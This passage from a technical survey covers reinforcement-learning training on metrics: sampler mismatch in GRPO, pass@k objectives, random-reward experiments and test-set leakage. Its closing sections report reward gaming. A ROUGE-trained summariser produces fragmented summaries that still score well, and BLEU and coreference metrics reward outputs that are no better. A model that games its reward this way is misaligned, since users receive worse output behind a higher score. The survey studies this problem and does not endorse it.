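This is consistent with the 2025 result. Evolution strategies need only the noise and the reward, whereas GRPO uses the gradient of an answer's log-probability and assumes that the model sampled the answer. A greedy answer from an altered copy of the model violates that assumption, and the usual correction for samples from another model does not apply. This is a plausible cause of the instability, though the experiment does not isolate it.

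### Choosing the output with the best expected score

Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses the metric at test time instead. The model samples a set of outputs $y_1, \ldots, y_N$, which stand in for the unknown reference, and the decoder returns the candidate that agrees with them best on average:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in C}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{metric}(y, y_j)$$

The candidates C are often the same samples. If the metric is whether two final answers match, the method reduces to a majority vote, which is a common way to use language models on mathematics problems.

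Minimum Bayes risk decoding also helps in coreference when greedy decoding goes wrong because a cluster's probability is split across several links. Suppose there are only three mentions, a, b and c, and b is linked to a. The model gives a probability of 0.53 to c being in their cluster, divided between the links to a and b, and 0.47 to c being alone. Greedy decoding leaves c alone because neither link has a probability above 0.47. The two clusterings have a B³ F1 of 0.714 when scored against each other, so joining c to the cluster has an expected score of 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.714 = 0.866, compared with 0.848 for leaving it alone. Minimum Bayes risk decoding therefore joins c to the cluster.

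Like training on expected reward, this decoder favours the output with the best average score against the possible correct answers, but it uses the model's samples in place of those answers. It computes this choice for each input, whereas policy gradients train the parameters to make it.

Training on expected reward probably doesn't combine well with a decoder that averages over samples from the model. The decoder needs samples that reflect the model's uncertainty, and likelihood training is meant to produce a distribution that gives such samples. Training on expected reward concentrates the samples on a few outputs, which leaves the decoder little to average over.

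In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2022) used a neural metric in this way for translation, and human raters preferred the results to those of beam search. The method is slow because scoring 100 candidates against 100 samples takes 10,000 metric evaluations per sentence. In *MBR and QE Finetuning*, Finkelstein and Freitag (2023) avoided this computation at test time by training the model on its own minimum Bayes risk outputs, after which a faster decoder also produced better translations. Like Chen and colleagues' small network, the model was trained by likelihood on targets from a slower decoder.

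### Truncated and tempered sampling

Language models usually sample at test time, but seldom from their full distribution. They usually use top-p sampling, top-k sampling (which keeps only the k most probable words), a lower temperature or some combination of these. Training answers can be generated with the same settings. Wang, Steeves and Liu showed in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (October 2026) how this can go wrong when the answers come from the truncated distribution while the gradient is still that of the full one.

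The proof that a baseline adds no bias assumes that the model samples from its own distribution, π. Suppose a truncated sampler μ picks the next word. If c is a constant added to every advantage and η is the learning rate, the scores then move on average by an extra

$$\eta\, c\,(\mu - \pi)$$

If π gives three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sampler keeps the top two, then μ is 0.667, 0.333 and 0. A positive c sharpens the distribution by raising the first two scores and lowering the third, while a negative c does the opposite and flattens it.

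Entropy, $H = -\sum_v \pi_v \log \pi_v$, measures how spread out the distribution is. For small steps it changes by

$$\Delta H = -\eta\, c\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \sum_v (\mu_v - \pi_v)\,\pi_v\,(\log \pi_v + H)$$

In the example, δ is 0.026. Wang and colleagues prove that δ is positive for every sampler sharper than the model, that is, every sampler for which the ratio μ/π never falls as π rises. These include top-k, top-p and temperatures below 1. For flatter samplers, such as those with temperatures above 1, δ is negative. Under this sign law, whether a positive constant lowers or raises entropy depends only on the sampler.

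The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so it is not obvious where a constant would come from. It comes from the length of the answers. Suppose three correct answers have 400 tokens each and one wrong answer runs to 2,000. With the group mean as the baseline, the advantages are +0.25 three times and −0.75 once. Averaged over tokens instead of answers, they come to

$$\frac{3 \times 400 \times 0.25 - 2000 \times 0.75}{3200} = -0.375$$

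Under truncated sampling, this negative net advantage flattens the distribution. If the developers compute the baseline and then leave out the overlong answer, the net advantage becomes +0.25 and the distribution sharpens. A minor choice about overlong answers can thus change whether entropy rises or falls.

Wang and colleagues confirmed this on a 2-billion-parameter model. Leaving out overlong answers lowered entropy, while counting them as failures raised it. The difference nearly disappeared with exact sampling from the full distribution and reversed at a temperature of 1.2, as the law predicts.

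Importance weighting, the standard correction for samples from another distribution, barely reduced the effect of truncation. It multiplies each word's update by π/μ, the model's probability for the word divided by the sampler's. For every word the sampler keeps, that ratio equals the total probability of the kept words, which averaged 0.99, so 98% of the effect remained. Two remedies worked in these short runs. One adjusts the baseline so that the net advantage is zero. The other computes the gradient for the truncated distribution, by rescaling the probabilities of the kept words to sum to one.

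The larger test used a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model that scored 78.7% on held-out mathematics problems. Each version trained for ten more steps, with four random seeds, and every evaluation used truncated sampling.

| Sampling in training | Correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated | None | 75.3% |
| Truncated | Net advantage set to zero | 83.5% |
| Truncated | Gradient of the truncated distribution | 84.2% |
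| Exact | None | 84.0% |
| Exact | Net advantage set to zero | 84.2% |

Under truncation, the two corrections gained 8.2 and 8.8 points over the uncorrected version. Under exact sampling, zeroing the net advantage produced no gain beyond chance. The starting model had already trained for 20 steps without any correction, so part of the gain may be recovery from earlier damage.

The table also shows that training with exact sampling did as well as training on the truncated distribution, even though the test used a truncated sampler. It mattered that the gradient was computed for the distribution that produced the answers, but once it was, using the test-time sampler in training brought no visible benefit, at least over ten steps.

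Zeroing the net advantage is also not enough for long runs. Wrong answers tend to contain more positions where the model's predictions are uncertain, and truncation removes more probability there. Negative advantages push the model away from the sampler at those positions, which flattens the model's distribution. Truncation then removes even more probability, and the push gets stronger. In 100-step runs on the smaller model, entropy passed 0.5 at step 17 with no correction and at about step 34 with the net advantage at zero. With the net advantage at zero, accuracy fell from 55.7% at step 25 to 23.0% at step 50. Training on the gradient of the truncated distribution avoided the problem and reached 69.2% at step 100. Wang and colleagues found that seven of the 55 training systems and recipes that disclosed their sampler trained with such a mismatch and did not correct it.

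A separate mismatch arises even with exact sampling, because the software that generates the answers and the software that computes the gradients carry out the same arithmetic differently, so they give the same word slightly different probabilities. *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, importance weighting with a cap on large weights.

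Sometimes the difference is deliberate, as when developers store the deployed model's numbers at lower precision to make it faster. In *Sampler Replay*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) argue that training should then improve the low-precision model, since that is the one people will use. Their method records the low-precision model's internal values as it writes an answer and substitutes them when the training software computes the gradient. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a version that also gave less weight to words where the two models disagreed scored 55.9%, compared with 45.6% for a method that in effect substitutes only the final word scores. On a larger model that routes each word through a few specialised subnetworks, the two methods did equally well.

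### Several attempts at the same problem

Some systems can attempt a problem several times and use an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests, to find a correct answer among the attempts. The score that matters is then pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k, \qquad \nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k\,(1 - p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

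For a single problem, training on pass@k therefore moves the parameters in the same direction as ordinary training, which follows ∇p, but with a different weight. With k = 10, the weight is 6.3 for a problem that the model solves 5% of the time and 0.02 for one that it solves half the time. It falls below 1, the weight in ordinary training, when the success rate exceeds about 23%.

The success rate is unknown in practice, so training has to estimate the gradient from n sampled answers, of which some number c are correct. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derived an unbiased estimate that only changes the rewards. A correct answer gets k/n. A wrong answer gets

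$$\frac{k}{n}\left(1 - \binom{n-1-c}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{n-1}{k-1}\right)$$

The bracketed term is the probability that k − 1 of the other answers, picked at random, include a correct one. A wrong answer doesn't lower the score of a group that contains a correct one, so it gets nearly full credit when correct answers are common. With 16 answers and k = 8, a correct answer gets 0.5. A wrong one gets 0.23 if only one answer is correct and 0.4999 if eight are. When eight are correct, right and wrong answers get almost the same credit, so the problem has almost no effect on training.

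The same approach works for scores that allow partial credit, such as the share of unit tests passed. The objective is then max@k, the expected score of the best of k samples. If three answers score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the best of two is 0.5 for one pair and 0.9 for the other two, so the estimate of max@2 is the average over the three pairs, 0.767. This objective favours risk, which Walder and Karkhanis illustrate with a toy case where the reward rises towards a cliff edge and is zero beyond it. As k grows, the best policy moves closer to the edge, because more failures are acceptable if one sample lands just short of it.

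The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was trained on competition mathematics with 16 answers per problem. The columns give the percentage of test problems solved within each number of attempts.

| Trained for | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | **22.24** | 25.35 | 30.73 | 37.08 | 42.59 |
| k = 2 | 21.46 | **28.61** | 32.92 | 39.59 | 45.34 |
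| k = 4 | 21.25 | 27.15 | **34.93** | 41.71 | 47.05 |
| k = 8 | 20.69 | 26.78 | 33.68 | **42.62** | **48.37** |

For one, two, four and eight attempts, the model trained for that number scored best, although some neighbouring scores differ by little more than their standard errors of 0.5 to 0.8. Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern, and so did both models on programming problems. The match need not be exact, and a noisy gradient can outweigh the benefit of matching. An earlier method that requires k to equal the number of sampled answers scored only 44.82 on 16 attempts, less than the model trained for eight, and Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to its noisier gradient.

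Training for success within eight attempts (pass@8) left the model 1.55 points worse at a single attempt than ordinary training did. The way pass@8 training weights problems could by itself explain the gap. Once the model solves a problem half the time, pass@8 training does little to make it more reliable on that problem, whereas ordinary training keeps improving it.

Pass@k training can also make single-attempt accuracy fall from where it started. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trace this to the parameters that all problems share. Improving the model on one problem can make it worse on another. If $w_k$ is the weight above and a(x) measures how far improving problem x also improves the average success rate, the gradients of pass@k and pass@1 satisfy

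$$\langle \nabla\,\text{pass@}k,\ \nabla\,\text{pass@}1\rangle = \mathbb{E}_x\big[w_k(x)\,a(x)\big]$$

The two objectives conflict when this is negative, which happens if the problems with large weights are mostly ones whose improvement hurts the rest.

Suppose the model solves half the problems 50% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, and a parameter change would raise the second rate to 6% but lower the first to 48%. The average success rate for one attempt would fall from 27.5% to 27%, so ordinary training would avoid the change. With ten attempts, the share of problems solved would rise from 70.0% to 73.0%, because the easier problems are almost certain to be solved either way, so pass@10 training would make the change. As with the greedy decoder, the harm arises because the model cannot improve everything at once.

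Walder and Karkhanis avoided much of the trade-off by training for k = 8 during the first 1,500 steps and for k = 1 afterwards. The final model did better than one trained the ordinary way for every number of attempts above one, and no worse for a single attempt.

On very hard problems there may be no trade-off. Walder and Karkhanis also trained Gemma 2 on the easier part of the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles, which were still hard for a model of its size. Ordinary training stalled, and the model solved only 12% of the training puzzles over the whole run. Training for k = 8 raised that to 84%. On new puzzles, it raised the success rate from 8% to 45% with 16 attempts, and from 2% to 27% with one.

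## Whether the gains come from the reward or from a sharper distribution

Training on a metric can raise scores for reasons unrelated to the metric. Policy gradient training mostly samples outputs that the model already favours. If it makes those outputs more probable, the average sample may improve even when the reward carries no information. Choshen and colleagues suspect that much of the gain from reinforcement learning in translation comes from this. They call it the peakiness effect, where peakiness is how much probability the model puts on its few most likely options.

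Training usually draws between 1 and 20 samples per sentence and makes at most about 100 passes through the data. It therefore samples only a few different words in any one context (a source sentence and the words translated so far). A better word that starts with a low probability is hardly ever sampled, so training rarely reinforces it. BLEU is also never negative, so without a baseline even a poor sample can become more probable.

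### Informative and constant rewards

Choshen and colleagues first tested this by simulating a single word choice, using one softmax over 30,715 tokens with starting scores from a translation model. The target token had a reward of 2, the ten tokens with the highest starting scores had a reward of 1, and all others had 0. REINFORCE made the target the most probable token within 100,000 updates only when the target started in second place. When the target started below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates. Minimum risk training also succeeded from second place and struggled from third, although it sharpened the distribution much less.

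The simulation applied a million updates to a single context, roughly the number Choshen and colleagues estimate for a whole translation run. This favored REINFORCE, because real training spreads its updates over many contexts. But a real network also shares its parameters between contexts, so reinforcing a word in one sentence can also raise its probability in others, and the simulation leaves out this effect.

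They also tried a constant reward of 1 for every token. On average, this leaves the scores unchanged, but each update raises the probability of whichever token the model sampled. Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first option's probability rises to 0.76 in the 70% of cases where the model samples it and falls to 0.54 in the rest. The average entropy after one update is 0.594, down from 0.611, so the distribution becomes slightly sharper on average. In the simulation, one such update lowered the average entropy from 2.90 to 2.85.

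The same thing seemed to happen in real translation. Training a German-to-English model on BLEU raised its score from 30.31 to 30.73 and lowered the average entropy of its word choices from 3.45 to 2.82. Training it with a constant reward of 1 instead raised the score to 30.72. After training, the model ranked the correct word first more often and second less often, but the lower ranks hardly changed. In about half the contexts where the original model did not rank the correct word first, that word was not in the top three either, so the simulation suggests that this training could not correct those mistakes.

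### Translation under domain shift

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that Choshen and colleagues' model had little left to learn, because its reinforcement learning used the same data as its earlier training. They compared two German-to-English setups, running each three times. In one, the model trained on TED talks and then received BLEU rewards on the same talks. In the other, it trained on data from a 2015 news translation task and then had to adapt to the talks from rewards alone.

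The scores below use a beam of five. The last column gives the relative rise in the average probability of the top token.

| Training | BLEU, same domain | BLEU, new domain | Rise in top token, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 | |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward, shifted so that some rewards are negative | 34.30 | 23.50 | 88% |
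| BLEU reward, average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |

Sharpening cannot explain the gains under domain shift. In the new domain, the constant reward sharpened the distribution most but lowered scores as training went on, and with a smaller learning rate it gained only 0.09 points. Likelihood training on the reference translations reached the highest score, 29.38, while raising the top token's probability by only 25%.

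The results within one domain are less decisive. The constant reward gained only 0.01 points there, compared with the 0.41 Choshen and colleagues reported, but it also raised the top token's probability by only 1%. Because it hardly sharpened the model's distribution, this run is weak evidence about the effect of sharpening alone. The largest gain from any reward was 0.56 points, so Choshen and colleagues' explanation could still hold where a model already fits its data well.

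The table also shows the value of negative rewards. When a sample scores below the baseline, training makes it less probable. The probability it loses goes to all other options, including those the model has never sampled.

When Choshen and colleagues subtracted a constant to bring the average reward to zero, their model stopped learning, and they took this as a sign that the earlier gain had not come from the reward. But Kiegeland and Kreutzer's baseline added almost two points in the new domain, and Kreutzer and colleagues had seen a similar benefit in 2017. These findings would be compatible if Choshen and colleagues' model had little left to learn.

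Kiegeland and Kreutzer also counted how often the correct word was at each rank before and after training. Sampling at a higher temperature and using a baseline each moved more correct words out of the lowest rank. Low-ranked words can therefore rise, contrary to what the simulation suggested. But a word affects the greedy output only once it ranks first, so the test doesn't show that learning often changes a translation.

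### What greedy decoding reveals

The simplest way to sharpen a distribution is to lower the temperature, which makes samples more like the greedy output without changing that output. This improves the samples only if the greedy output is good. In the running example, the greedy output for mention c is wrong, so lowering the temperature to 0.1 cuts the share of correct samples from 53% to 2%.

Comparing greedy and sampled scores before and after training helps to separate the effect of the reward from that of a sharper distribution. If only the sampled score rises, sharpening is enough to explain it. If the greedy score rises too, training has changed which options are most probable, and a second run with a constant or random reward shows whether the metric caused that change. Beam search is less useful here because lowering the temperature alone can change which complete sentence is most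 probable.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer also report scores for greedy decoding. In the new domain, these rose from 19.74 to 24.31 with the average-reward baseline and to 26.98 with minimum risk training, but again did not improve with the constant reward. The first two models had therefore learned from the reward to rank better words first.

Clark and Manning's coreference model decoded greedily and chose each link independently, so uniformly sharpening its distribution could not have changed its evaluation scores. REINFORCE's small gain must therefore come from links that changed rank, but a control run would be needed to tell whether the B³ reward or chance caused those changes.

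### Random rewards for language models

The dispute returned in 2025 with language models trained on checkable answers. A constant reward gives GRPO no gradient, so the natural control is a reward decided by coin toss. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

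| The model gets a reward when | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 29.1 |
| The answer matches the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| The answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| The answer is in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards gave. But they mostly failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and some of those models got worse.

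Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to a habit from pretraining. The Qwen model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although nothing executed the code, and those answers were right much more often than the others. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in over 90% of its answers. Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without further training. With correct rewards, the use of code first rose and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, so it seems to have learned more from those rewards than to write code more often.

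#### The role of clipping

Shao and colleagues think that random rewards favour a model's existing habits because of clipping. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than a set limit, usually 20%, clipping stops it from moving further in that direction. A token that starts at 0.85 cannot reach the upper limit, which would be 1.02, so clipping can only push its probability up, whereas a token that starts at 0.5 can reach either limit.

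Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. When they trained the same model with random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that it contributed at least 17 times less than the ordinary update. Several runs improved without clipping, and some runs with clipping got worse. Shao and colleagues had found the reverse, though their results without clipping varied widely with the random seed.

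Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases, so sharpening alone does not explain these gains. On harder training problems, the Qwen model's entropy could fall without any lasting improvement.

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do them less damage. If a group of G answers contains n correct ones, correct rewards would give those answers a total advantage, before division by the standard deviation, of n(G − n)/G. Random rewards reduce this on average by

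$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = \frac{n\,(G - n)}{G}$$

With 12 correct answers out of 16, the damage is 3, and with 8 it is 4. However, the average damage equals the whole advantage, so random rewards on average give correct answers no advantage. The formula can explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but not why they improve.

#### Low baselines and leaked problems

Part of the improvement may come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model with a good prompt. According to *Spurious Rewards*, a summary on Graphcore's research blog, critics put the original model's accuracy at 64.3% instead of 49.4%. That would reduce the gain from random rewards from 21.4 points to 6.5.

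Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the chat format used in training lowered the starting score. With greedy decoding and no chat format, the original model did about as well as the trained model did with the format. They also found signs that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1, but it did this for none of the problems published later.

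To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and rewarded answers by how close they were to the correct answer. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model. Random rewards gave unstable results with little or no gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model much worse. This is strong evidence that leaked problems inflated the original result. It is also similar to Kiegeland and Kreutzer's finding that informative rewards matter most on unfamiliar data.

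*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the network for the layers that retrieve memorised answers. Its tests count every question that the model gets right only after training as leaked. But the model could have learned to solve such a question, so this assumes part of what the tests are meant to show.

Leaks do not easily explain some other results. Chen and colleagues took a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers and trained it with random rewards and no clipping. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy collapsed. A smaller Qwen model, which may have seen the test, gained much less. But they also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm.

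#### The same random rewards, different models

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of one OLMo 2 model, using newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. The earlier version came from the end of general pretraining, and the later one had begun a further stage on selected, more task-focused text. Both trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each.

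| Source of the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from identical data, so the quality of the sampled answers cannot fully explain the gains. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later version already had abilities it did not use reliably, and that random updates can sometimes bring them out. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. One version's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never passed 23% without it.

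A random reward contains no information about correct answers, but picking the best of 16 runs by test score adds some, as selection does in evolution strategies. The average gains are therefore fairer evidence than the best runs, and they are still positive for the later version.

*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, considers the cause of the gains unresolved because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Poor prompting, leaked problems and unused abilities could each explain part of the gains, and each would make a random reward look useful on a familiar benchmark.

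### New solutions or likelier ones

Even a correct reward might only raise the probability of solutions the model could already find. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing the pass@k of models before and after GRPO-style training in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

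Lucky guesses probably don't explain this. Programs had to pass unit tests, which is hard to do by guessing. Yue and colleagues also read the original model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems.

When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original model's, it improved slightly but still solved fewer problems than the original when both were given many attempts. If training had only sharpened the distribution evenly, raising the temperature should have restored most of the lost solutions. Training must therefore also have moved probability away from some correct solutions. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions beat the original at every number of attempts.

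Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give an explanation similar to that of Choshen and colleagues. Problems that the model often solves produce most of the useful samples, so they dominate the updates, and this can make correct solutions to other problems less likely. In their experiments, pass@256 fell below the original model's after about 300 steps, while single-attempt accuracy kept rising. When they trained only on problems with a low success rate and penalised the model for losing earlier behaviour, pass@k improved.

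Training on wrong answers helps limit this narrowing. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained models on only their correct or only their incorrect answers. Training on correct answers alone quickly lowered entropy and made the models repeat wording that had succeeded before. Training on incorrect answers alone kept entropy higher and led to more new wording, but one model ended up producing garbled text. Training on both worked best, which agrees with Kiegeland and Kreutzer's results on negative rewards. However, new wording does not necessarily mean a new solution.

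Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning adds ability. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the Qwen model trained with correct rewards outperformed the best of 16 answers from the original model. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed clearly ahead of their originals up to 16 attempts, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank. But 16 attempts are too few to test Yue and colleagues' finding, because their original models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up.

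The disagreement depends partly on what counts as new. A softmax gives every possible answer some probability, so with enough attempts the original model could produce any solution. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It solves the problem about once in 38,000 attempts, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is less than 1%. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model solves the problem 37% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before. Wu and colleagues similarly explain their result as a transfer of reliable single-step arithmetic to longer calculations.

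Such gains are possible only if the model gets some reward at the start of training. When a model succeeds once in 38,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers almost never contains a correct one, and without one GRPO does not improve the model. Shorter problems that use the same steps can provide some reward, and so can scoring partly correct answers, as with the graded reward that Wu and colleagues used. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from fairly short training runs on models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it is a weak guide to what much longer training on varied problems can add.

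## When a higher metric score means a better output

Even when the reward itself causes a gain in the metric, the output may not be better. B³, BLEU and ROUGE are proxies for what people want, which is a correct clustering, a faithful translation or a useful summary. Checking whether the output improved therefore requires another measure, such as a different metric or human ratings.

### What the coreference metrics miss

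Each of the usual coreference metrics gives high scores to some bad clusterings. The table shows the scores of four outputs for the small example with gold clusters {a, b, c} and {d}. The last column shows LEA, the link-based metric that Le and Titov also used as a training loss.

| Output | MUC | B³ | CEAFe | LEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c, d} | 0.800 | 0.769 | 0.571 | 0.600 |
| {a, b}, {c, d} | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.733 | 0.333 |
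| {a}, {b}, {c}, {d} | 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| {a, d}, {b}, {c} | 0 | 0.600 | 0.467 | 0 |

MUC penalizes merging only lightly, because joining two clusters adds just one wrong link, however large the clusters are. Moosavi and Strube (2016), in *Which Coreference Evaluation Metric Do You Trust?*, put all the gold mentions of the English 2012 test set into a single cluster. This output had a MUC F1 of 87.91, while one of the best systems of the time scored 72.60.

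B³ and CEAFe have a different flaw. In the last row, the output's only link is wrong, but B³ is still 0.600. Both metrics count the mentions that an output cluster shares with a gold cluster, and a mention's output cluster and gold cluster always share at least that mention. Moosavi and Strube tested the effect on a real system's output. They took gold mentions that the system had missed and joined them into 1,350 wrong pairs. B³ rose from 60.52 to 62.21 and CEAFe from 57.05 to 58.35, while MUC fell.

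Another problem is that CEAFe's one-to-one pairing of clusters can favor a system that finds fewer mentions. Suppose a gold cluster has eight mentions. One system finds all eight but splits them into two clusters of four, and another finds only four of them. CEAFe gives the first system 0.444 and the second 0.667, because one of the first system's clusters is left unpaired, which earns no credit and lowers precision. B³ reverses the ranking, giving them 0.667 and 0.400.

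LEA counts correct links and weights each cluster by its size. A cluster E of two or more mentions has link(E) = |E|(|E| − 1)/2 links, and recall is

$$R = \frac{\sum_G |G| \sum_S \text{link}(G \cap S) / \text{link}(G)}{\sum_G |G|}$$

Precision swaps the roles of G and S. A mention alone in its cluster has one link, to itself, which counts only if the mention is also alone in the other clustering. The output {a, b}, {c, d} contains one of the three links in {a, b, c} and does not leave d alone, so recall is (3 × 1/3 + 1 × 0)/4 = 0.25. Precision is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0)/4 = 0.5, and F1 is 0.333.

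Moosavi and Strube argue that averaging three unreliable scores doesn't produce a reliable one. In the 2012 shared task, one system ranked ninth on the average but fifth on LEA. Two of the systems above it on the average each included more than 1,700 gold mentions without a single correct link, while it included 757.

LEA has an oddity too, in that adding one wrong mention to an otherwise correct cluster lowers the score by the same amount whatever the cluster's size. The case for LEA is also based on how it treats known errors, and nobody in that work checked whether a higher LEA makes the clusters more useful. Usefulness depends on the application. Moosavi and Strube note that summarisation and question answering need high precision, whereas F1 weights precision and recall equally.

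### Whether coreference gains carried over

Clark and Manning rewarded only B³ because MUC is flawed and CEAF is slow to compute, but their gains from reward rescaling mostly carried over to MUC and CEAF.

Le and Titov tested more metrics. Their best relaxed B³ loss raised LEA from 57.52 to 58.13, a slightly larger gain than on B³ itself. Scoring entities instead of links had already raised LEA to 57.89 without a metric in the loss. The relaxed B³ loss added 0.24 points to both B³ and LEA, but it lowered BLANC, which also gives credit for keeping unrelated mentions apart, from 63.30 to 63.10.

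Clusters that score higher on all of these metrics may still not be more useful, because every metric compares them with the same gold clusters. Neither paper tested its clusters in an application.

### ROUGE and readable summaries

Gains carry over less reliably in summarisation. Edunov and colleagues trained a headline generator on each of three ROUGE scores, mixing expected risk with the word-level loss. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the output and reference share, ROUGE-2 counts the word pairs they share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order.

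| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (smoothed likelihood) | 36.53 | 18.10 | 33.93 |
| ROUGE-1 | 36.96 | 17.61 | 34.18 |
| ROUGE-2 | 36.65 | 18.32 | 34.07 |
| ROUGE-L | 36.70 | 17.88 | 34.29 |

Each reward worked best for its own metric. Rewarding ROUGE-1 raised it by 0.43 points but lowered ROUGE-2 by 0.49, probably because a model can raise its ROUGE-1 score by including the right words in the wrong order. Only the ROUGE-2 reward raised all three scores. The differences are small, and Edunov and colleagues don't report variation between runs for this test.

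Human readers noticed a much larger problem in longer summaries. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained a model with a policy gradient, using ROUGE-L as the reward and the greedy summary's score as the baseline. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 news articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
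|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both losses | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

In experiments by Paulus and colleagues, the model with the highest ROUGE scores wrote the worst summaries. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button trailed off into fragments such as "In 11 races" and "To lead 2,000 laps". It still scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the likelihood-trained model's summary, because ROUGE measures word overlap regardless of whether the words form sentences. When they tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

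Adding the likelihood loss fixed the readability problem and kept part of the ROUGE gain, but it didn't make the summaries accurate. In the same example, the summary from the model trained on both losses described Button as another driver's team-mate, which the article does not support.

A reward can do less damage if it controls only part of the system. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) used reinforcement learning to select sentences from an article, and the system then rewrote those sentences. Readers comparing summaries of 100 articles ranked its summaries above an earlier model's for relevance and readability. The two models differed in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, but it shows that a system trained partly on a metric can write readable summaries.

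### BLEU and human ratings of translations

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes translation models trained first on likelihood and then on a sentence-level BLEU reward. For English to French, the second stage raised the BLEU score of an ensemble of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. But the average human rating of the translations, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44.

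The test used only 500 sentences, and the BLEU gain was small. An older phrase-based system in the same comparison scored 37.0 BLEU and a rating of 3.87. If ratings rose with BLEU at the same rate across all these systems, a gain of 0.81 BLEU would correspond to about 0.14 rating points, which a test this small might miss. The result therefore doesn't prove that the translations were no better. Google still left the reward out of its experiments on production data because it doubted that the method improved real translation quality.

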